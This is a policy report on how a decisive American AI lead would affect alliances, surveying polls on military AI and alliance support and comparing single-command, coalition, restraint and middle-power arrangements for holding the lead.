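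BSt Europe's *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests* (October 2026) gives a less bleak picture. The United States was still the ally that EU citizens valued most, though its standing had dropped sharply since 2024 while Britain and Canada had gained. This need not contradict Henley's figure, because a person can rank the United States above every other partner without calling it an ally. Americans were twice as likely to consider Europe trustworthy as Europeans were to say the same of the United States. A large majority of Europeans and a narrow majority of Americans thought Europe should go its own way.

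Euronews' *Do EU citizens want the bloc to limit its reliance on foreign tech?* (2026) reported that Europeans want to depend less on foreign technology suppliers. It came out 12 days after the June order, so most of the interviews probably took place before the order. Opinion about AI itself is less settled. Dessewffy's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50 percent of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said AI already harms society, against 35 percent in continental Europe. Between 41 and 45 percent of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or had no view on AI's merits.

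These results show that many Europeans distrust the United States and want to rely less on foreign technology, but not how Europeans would react to a decisive American lead in AI, which many have probably never considered.

### Opinion on military AI

The broadest recent evidence on military AI comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

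Average ratings were above the scale's midpoint of 4 almost everywhere. The automatic defence system had the lowest rating in every country, but it fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. Support differed little between countries, and about 95 percent of the variation was between people within the same country.

Respondents also rated how much they trusted the United States to behave responsibly. In Britain, support for military AI was 0.04 points higher for each step up the trust scale, so moving from the lowest trust to the highest would add only about a quarter of a point. Across the nine countries, moving from the lowest to the highest rating of AI's benefits to society would add about 2.7 points. In the six European countries, all of them NATO allies, opinion on military AI seems to depend much more on views of AI than on trust in the United States.

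People who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may expect rivals to build it anyway. If so, fear of AI could as easily lead voters to support an alliance with the strongest AI power as to oppose one.

American voters might slow their forces down by demanding human control over lethal force. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults, 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with equal support among Democrats and Republicans (Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026)). That would help allies, because waiting for human decisions would leave more time to consult them.

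### How a survey experiment works

An ordinary poll cannot show what causes an opinion. Britons who trust the United States may also differ from other Britons in age, party or interest in the news, and any of these could explain their views on military AI. In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a question or story that differ in one detail and give each respondent one at random. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a larger difference between their answers than chance would produce must come from that detail.

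In March 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,098 American adults whether allies should help the United States when it asks, and whether the United States should help allies when they ask (*Alliances Experiment*, 2026). A random half was first asked whether allies should help the United States. In that half, 57 percent said the United States should help its allies, compared with 51 percent in the other half. The figures were 64 and 52 percent among Republicans, and 74 and 53 percent among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Democrats' answers hardly differed between the two halves.

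YouGov concludes that many Republicans see American help as part of an exchange. The overall difference between the two halves of the sample could be partly chance, since each had only about 550 people. Only 44 percent of respondents thought the United States needed help from allies, and 26 percent thought it did not. If a decisive lead in AI made allied help look unnecessary, voters who see help as an exchange would have less reason to support helping allies in return.

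### Whether American voters would defend an ally

*Military Alliances and Public Support for War* (Tomz and Weeks 2021) reports experiments in which Americans were much more willing to defend a country against armed attack if the United States had a formal alliance with it. Respondents worried about the reputation of the United States and felt a moral obligation to be fair and loyal. The effect was largest when intervening was costly, when the United States had little at stake and when the victim was not a democracy.

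After a decisive lead, the United States would have little at stake in many of its alliances, and this is where Tomz and Weeks find that a promise counts most. Their result is probably the best evidence that voters would restrain a president who wanted to abandon an ally. Other experiments add qualifications:

- Tomz, Weeks and Bansak (2023), in *How membership in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization transforms public support for war*, gave 14,000 voters in 13 NATO countries a story in which Russia attacked Bosnia, Finland, Georgia or Sweden. Voters in every country were far more willing to defend the victim if the story placed it in NATO. But the effect was much stronger among people who thought NATO was valuable for their own country.
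- Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* describes an experiment in six countries. An alliance raised support for intervention most in Britain, followed by the United States, Russia, China, and then India and Brazil.
- Alberto Gomez, Winger and Sukin (2025), in *Allies and partners*, asked 2,021 Americans about a Chinese attack on a state in the region. The state's relationship with the United States affected support for it, but people disliked retaliating against China whatever that relationship was.

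The result on NATO's perceived value is the most worrying for allies. If a president convinced voters that AI had made NATO useless to the United States, much of the protective effect might disappear. An AI lead would also make retaliation against China safer, which could reduce the reluctance that Alberto Gomez and colleagues found.

### Whether American voters would punish an ally

A dominant United States is more likely to pressure an ally than to desert it outright, and American voters offer much less protection against pressure. In December 2024, Kiratli (2025, *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion*) gave 1,502 eligible American voters five short scenarios each. In every scenario an unnamed ally defied the United States, for example by underspending on defence, buying Russian and Chinese weapons or breaking American sanctions against a third country, and the United States responded. Respondents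 rated their agreement with the American response from 0 to 10.

| American response | Average agreement | Difference if the ally is a democracy, not an authoritarian state |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 4.8 | +0.5 |
| Denounce the ally publicly | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Impose economic penalties | 6.2 | −0.3 |
| Reduce military support | 6.4 | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Break the alliance | 5.8 | −0.6 |

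Voters preferred every punishment to inaction, and rated even breaking the alliance a point higher than doing nothing. They were somewhat less willing to punish democratic allies, mainly when the punishment was breaking the alliance. A formal treaty made no significant difference to support for any punishment. Voters judged underspending on defence least harshly and buying weapons from Russia or China most harshly.

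A Dutch refusal to copy American chip controls would be much like Kiratli's story about breaking sanctions, and the results suggest that the public would support a president who responded with economic penalties. But Kiratli's stories name no country and mention no cost to Americans. The August 2025 survey asked about real tariffs on real allies, and more Americans opposed them than supported them, with 43 percent against tariffs on South Korea and 46 percent against tariffs on Japan.

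Whether the ally had advanced or basic military capabilities made no difference either. Perhaps voters pay little attention to how useful an ally is. If so, an AI lead that made allies less useful might hardly change their views. But in the NATO experiment, the alliance's perceived value mattered a great deal. Kiratli suggests that voters might be more lenient towards an ally they thought indispensable against China or Russia, but did not test this.

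### An experiment on the size of the lead

No known experiment varies the size of the AI lead that people expect an ally to gain. Researchers could run one in Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States by telling half the respondents that the United States will be a year ahead in AI until rivals catch up, and the other half that no rival will ever catch up. Allied respondents would say whether their defense treaty with the United States was worth keeping, whether the United States would defend them, and how much their government should spend on its own AI. Americans would say whether they would defend each ally and share the best models with it. The forecast could also randomly vary whether Congress had guaranteed allied access by law, to test whether a promise offsets the fear of a permanent lead. It could also vary whether China or Russia still threatened the ally, since a decisive American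 lead might remove that threat and the need for protection. Detecting a shift of five percentage points would take about 1,570 people per version of the forecast, or roughly 3,100 in each country. Researchers would also have to check that respondents believed the forecast, since many people may find a permanent lead implausible.

### Why governments often depart from public opinion

Governments do not always follow public opinion. In 2023, 69 percent of South Koreans supported building a nuclear bomb, and in 2025, 68 percent supported it if North Korea's nuclear programme continued, but the government has not started to build one. American tariffs on allies stayed in place despite public opposition. The EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, within weeks of a poll in which one European in ten saw the United States as an ally.

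Governments have room to do this partly because many people hold no firm view. In the August 2025 survey, 51 percent of Americans took no side on whether their country's commitment to its Asian allies was sufficient. A president also depends most on voters from his or her own party, and Republicans were far more favourable to the tariffs than Democrats. Respondents also face no consequences for their answers, whereas a South Korean president who built a bomb would have to deal with American sanctions and the possible loss of American troops. This last explanation is incomplete, because 56 percent of South Koreans in Sukin and Seo's survey already expected sanctions if their country built one.

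Public opinion matters more when an issue is important enough to decide votes. The Korea Economic Institute cites the American withdrawal from Vietnam, which public opposition helped bring about. Losing the AI that runs hospitals or banks could become such an issue in an allied country, although voters there could punish only their own government, not the American one.

Governments also use public opinion to make promises credible. *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization* explains that leaders who break public promises suffer politically at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. Secret promises like Roosevelt's to Churchill create no audience cost, so an ally that wants American voters on its side should ask for a public guarantee of AI access. Kiratli's results suggest that even a public guarantee would give the ally little protection once a president had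 persuaded voters that the ally was uncooperative.

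## Whether a lead is safer with one state or with a coalition

An ally that cannot count on American voters to enforce a promise of AI access might prefer to change who holds the lead. People who think a decisive lead is possible disagree about who should hold it. Some want a single American command, some want a coalition of democracies, and others want nobody to race for a lead. Still others want several middle powers to stay strong whoever wins. Most of these writers base their arguments on safety rather than alliance politics, but each arrangement would give allies a different role.

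### One American command

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argues that a large lead gives developers time. Developers of superintelligence may have to stop for six months at a critical moment, or move much of their compute to alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The United States could do either with a two-year lead over China, but with a two-month lead it would keep going for fear that China would overtake it.

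He doubts that a treaty could provide the time instead. Cold War arms control was fairly stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a state that cheated gained little by building a few more, but a state that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that companies cannot protect such a lead from foreign spies and should not control a technology this powerful. He expects the American government to take charge by 2027 or 2028, through an arrangement like its contracts with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The leading laboratories would more or less voluntarily merge, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He suggests that the Senate confirm the main officials, because the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb even from the vice-president. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise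 not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on who may have the technology.

Protection against theft is the best argument for a single command. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. A government can vet staff and restrict their travel in ways that a company competing for talent cannot.

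The case is weaker on how the United States would use the lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Aschenbrenner assumes Washington would spend the time it gained on safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. He also seems to assume that China would not attack first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct government control, but a president who wanted to hurry could presumably drop them.

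Aschenbrenner wants allies to take part and expects Washington to mobilise a coalition of democracies. He suggests the Quebec Agreement as a model for its inner circle, but Britain lost its access to American nuclear secrets three years after signing that agreement, so the model is not reassuring for allies. OODA Loop's *Behind the Curtain*, which draws on talks with executives and officials, describes a looser version in which like-minded countries would join an American-led "super-alliance", follow American rules on AI and strengthen its supply chain. Both versions would tie allies closely to the United States but give them little say in what it did with the lead.

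Neither a single state nor a coalition holds a decisive lead yet. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had come true or were on course. But the AI laboratories had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition.

### A coalition that shares the benefits

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep important chips and equipment from its rivals. The coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. Amodei says little in the essay about who would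 make decisions within the coalition.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, Britain, some EU states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia with companies such as Nvidia, ASML, TSMC and the leading AI developers. The partners would jointly order the next generation of chips, build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it. If this pilot worked, they would build a larger cluster every year or two. Chip companies might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership for a time, so that the riskiest training would happen in one place.

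Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, but last for feasibility. The national project comes first for security against theft, and the private project comes first for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

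He gives the United States three reasons to include its allies:

- **Cost.** He expects a frontier training run to cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the cluster about ten times as much. This reason has become weaker, because private companies now pay for most of the AI build-out.
- **Resources.** The allies have the chipmaking machines and factories, as well as cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia.
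- **Better decisions.** Allies that pay will want to see evidence before each step, so a single leader would find it harder to take a reckless decision in secret.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and bad for American security, whatever one's political preferences. A coalition that seeks military superiority is still racing against China, and several democracies may be no better than one at controlling a system that nobody knows how to control.

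### No race at all

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want to race. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states know this, they expect a race to create three dangers:

- **War.** China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project finished, perhaps with a limited cyber or conventional strike. It would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win. If China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely because such a project needs so much power and equipment. If China expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.
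- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- **The end of democracy at home.** The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier.

An allied coalition reduces mainly the last of these dangers, because several governments would be watching. China might fear a coalition a little less than a purely American project, but its nuclear deterrent would still be at risk.

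Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why a state might be tempted to build superintelligence. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not, and consider the two outcomes equally bad. They will choose to build, but the example leaves out the risk of war. If building also carried more than about an 11 percent risk of an equally disastrous war, the total risk of disaster would exceed 20 percent and they would do better to hold back.

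In the paper's game, two states each choose whether to race. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table reverses these last two payoffs, contradicting its text.) Each state wants to hold back if the other does, so the problem is trust. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will hold back too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to one in two.

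Rendall and colleagues add that the United States could lose the race, and that China does not seem to be trying to win one. American talk of a race may push China into one. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly objects that treating AI as a matter of national security helps to create the danger. This warning is reasonable, but Rendall and colleagues can judge only China's public behaviour, which would look much the same if China had a secret programme.

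Verification is the hardest part of this position. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That is harder to believe now than it was in 2024, because American companies now use their AI to build the next models. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make a ban hard to enforce. They put more hope in shared safety research, since no state wants its rival to lose control of its AI. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks for nuclear weapons for a similar reason.

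An agreement not to race would probably disturb alliances least. The United States would still need help against China, so its reasons for defending its allies would remain. Allies could also help enforce the agreement by controlling exports of chipmaking machines and memory. But the two superpowers might negotiate it between themselves and then expect Japan and the Netherlands to accept inspections and lost sales.

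### Several strong middle powers

Davidson, whose bargaining plan tells middle powers how to keep their access to AI, also asks whether the rest of the world should want them to succeed. He lives in Britain and admits that this biases him. His list on Forethought's site gives these advantages:

- If the United States dominated the world and its political system failed, the whole world would suffer the failure.
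- Many middle powers look like more robust democracies than the United States.
- They would want the United States to remain a democracy with competing AI companies, because that would give them a reliable ally and cheaper AI.
- The world could try out different political and legal systems.
- They could press the United States and China to pause or slow down.
- When several states bargain, they tend to appeal to shared moral norms.

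He also lists drawbacks. More strong states could mean more wars, and more competition to build dangerous technology or hand power to AI systems. It would be harder to keep everyone from using weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered diseases. Alerting middle powers to superintelligence could also make it arrive sooner.

Whether a lead is safer with one state or with a coalition depends on which kind of failure is more dangerous. Suppose each strong democracy has a 10 percent chance of collapsing into dictatorship. The chance that no strong democracy survives is 10 percent with one such state and 0.1 percent with three independent ones. Now suppose each strong state has a 5 percent chance of releasing an engineered disease. The chance of a release is 5 percent with one such state and about 26 percent with six. Having more strong states helps when one good government is enough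 to prevent a disaster, but hurts when one bad government is enough to cause one. Real governments also influence one another, so both calculations exaggerate the effect of adding states.

Davidson does not want middle powers to build frontier models, which limits the danger of extra competition. His view implies looser alliances than Aschenbrenner's or Amodei's, because a strong ally can refuse American demands. Those alliances might also last longer, since the United States would still have something to gain from them.

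### How the number of competitors affects risk

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of a race among AI developers that only one can win. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

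A team values a safe win of its own at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as disaster, and if *e* is 0, it does not care who wins.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, each one chooses safety *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, so more teams (*n*) and more enmity (*e*) mean less safety. If every team knows all the capabilities, safety depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ, so winning is worth *s* − Δ to it, while staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken.

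The table gives the average chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Number of teams | Capabilities unknown, *e* = 1 | Capabilities unknown, *e* = 0.5 | Capabilities known, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% |

The formula Δ/*e* supports Aschenbrenner, because a leader that doubles its lead can be twice as careful. But halving its rival's enmity would have the same effect, so measures that reassure China also improve safety. If China considered an American victory tolerable, it would be less tempted to cut corners, and the United States could then slow down safely.

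In the model, a national project and an allied one each count as one team against China, so the number of teams is no reason to prefer either. Both would reduce risk by merging competing American companies. Allies can improve the result by widening the lead with their chips and machines, or by making the leader less frightening. If allies built a separate frontier model, as in Leicht's $500 billion plan, they would add a competitor.

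Belfield wants the partnership to show adversaries some of its training plans and test results, but in the model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. However, the model leaves out war, and openness might well prevent a surprise attack. It also leaves out theft and domestic tyranny, and assumes that teams choose their level of safety only once. Its percentages are useful for comparing cases, not as forecasts.

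### Comparing the arrangements

The entries below are rough judgements based on all these writers' arguments. The column on strong middle powers assumes that they do not build frontier models themselves.

| Test | One American command | Allied coalition | Agreed restraint | Strong middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for safety work | Ample only if the lead is large | Perhaps more, with allied chips | Most, if states comply | Depends on the superpowers |
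| Pressure to race | High | High | Low while trust lasts | High between the superpowers |
| Risk of theft | Lower than in companies today | Higher than under one command | Less to steal, but secret projects are a danger | High if many states hold copies of models |
| Ability to stop or slow down | Quick, if the president wants to | Depends on the voting rule | Built in | Can press for a pause but not order one |
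| Concentration of power | Greatest | Great, with some outside checks | Least | Limited |
| Rival's fear of attack | Greatest | Somewhat lower | Low if verified | Perhaps lower, but with more states to watch |
| Loss of control over AI | Depends on the lead and on one government's caution | Similar, with more people checking | Least likely | Depends on who builds the AI |

Agreed restraint does best on most tests, but only if states comply. Someone who thinks China would cheat has to choose among the other options in the table. Of these, a coalition does better than a single command on concentration of power and on how much a rival would fear it, but worse on theft. It does better on stopping only if its members have real power over decisions, which Belfield doubts.

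### How members would decide

Belfield considers three voting rules: consensus, simple majority with one vote each, and votes that partly reflect members' contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. He thinks any of these could cause deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects Washington to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. The Multilateral Force failed in the 1960s over the same question of who could give the order.

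The effect of weighted voting depends on how votes are weighted. If they were weighted by AI compute, the United States would have about 80 percent of them, even if all the compute outside America and China belonged to allies. If they were weighted by economic output, the United States would have a little under half in a coalition with the members of Leicht's plan, and the other members could together outvote it. American officials would presumably insist on weighting by compute.

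Requiring consensus can make a project safer or more dangerous, depending on which decisions need it. If nine members each have an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing to a proposal, all nine will agree only 39 percent of the time. A proposal to pause would therefore fail more often than not if it needed consensus. But if each new training run needed consensus, any worried member could block it. Allies who care about safety should therefore ask for the right to consent to each new training run, which is narrower than a vote on everything and perhaps easier for Washington to accept. However, an ally could withhold consent to extract trade concessions, or a Chinese spy could influence the most vulnerable member.

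### Who would hold the weights

Physical control of the model's weights matters more than a promise of consultation. Belfield describes two ways to share a finished model. The partnership could run it centrally and let users in member countries connect to it, which better protects the weights from theft but lets allies be cut off. Or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, under inspection. Each copy would give an ally some independence for a while, but would also create another target for theft.

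Belfield would put the training cluster itself in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security. One practical reason is that spreading a training run over several places slows it down. In one experiment with a small model, the distributed run took about twice as long.

This location would make leaving much easier for the United States than for its partners. An ally that left would lose access to new models, while the United States would keep the cluster, the staff and the latest weights, and would lose only future money and supplies. The Joint Strike Fighter programme, Belfield's main model for the partnership, shows the problem. The United States developed the F-35 with its partners, but in 2019 it expelled Turkey, which made parts for the aircraft, after Turkey bought Russian air-defence missiles.

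Belfield argues that allies would still have leverage, because they could withhold their chips and start a project without the United States. He calls this second-best and doubts that Britain or France could replace American protection in East Asia. His plan to build in stages helps a little, since the partners decide again every year or two whether to continue, but it protects allies only while the United States still needs them.

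Belfield's section on chip controls contains a better safeguard, a cryptographic lock on chips that allows a large training run to begin only after every party has approved it. If the partnership used such chips, the United States could leave with the cluster but could not start a new large run on it. It could still run the models it already had, and it could build another cluster if it could get unlocked chips. The locks also need years of development. Still, they would give allies a veto that does not depend on an American promise, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could ask for them while their companies still make the machines and chips.

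### Reassuring the states outside

Whoever holds the lead has to convince China and Russia that it will not use that lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine which signals a suspicious rival should believe. Money that the United States spends up front proves little, since a government planning to attack later would also spend it to avoid being attacked now. A penalty for breaking the promise, such as a damaged reputation, works only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. A deposit that the United States would lose by attacking, such as chips held hostage abroad, is more promising if it is large enough.

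They also describe steps that the United States could take soon with its existing institutions. Each is weak alone, and they hope that several together would be more convincing:

- The president could appoint military and political leaders with a record of respecting other states' sovereignty.
- The Pentagon could stop using its most secretive category of programme, which it reports to only a few members of Congress, for weapons that AI helped to invent.
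- Congress could require consultation before any first strike. A 2014 bill covered only fighting that was expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might be over sooner.
- Congress could close gaps in its oversight of covert action, which the president can in some circumstances report to only eight of its members.

Their more speculative ideas include "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such weapons would have to recognise a real attack reliably, and would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the American arsenal.

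All of these steps bind the United States through its own laws and machines. A coalition would add foreign governments, and Belfield thinks a rival would fear a surprise attack less if an American president first had to persuade several allies. This would reassure a rival only if the president needed the allies' consent, and Belfield expects Washington merely to notify them.

Allies could even make a rival more afraid. Patell and Guest point out that the United States partly justified its 2025 strikes on Iran as the defence of another country, and that it could justify an AI-enabled attack as the defence of an ally. China might therefore see the American promise to defend Japan or South Korea as a pretext for an attack. To reduce this danger, and their own fear of being drawn into a war, those governments could ask for a treaty clause that forbids the United States from striking first in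 their defence without their consent. Britain once held a similar veto over American use of the atomic bomb.
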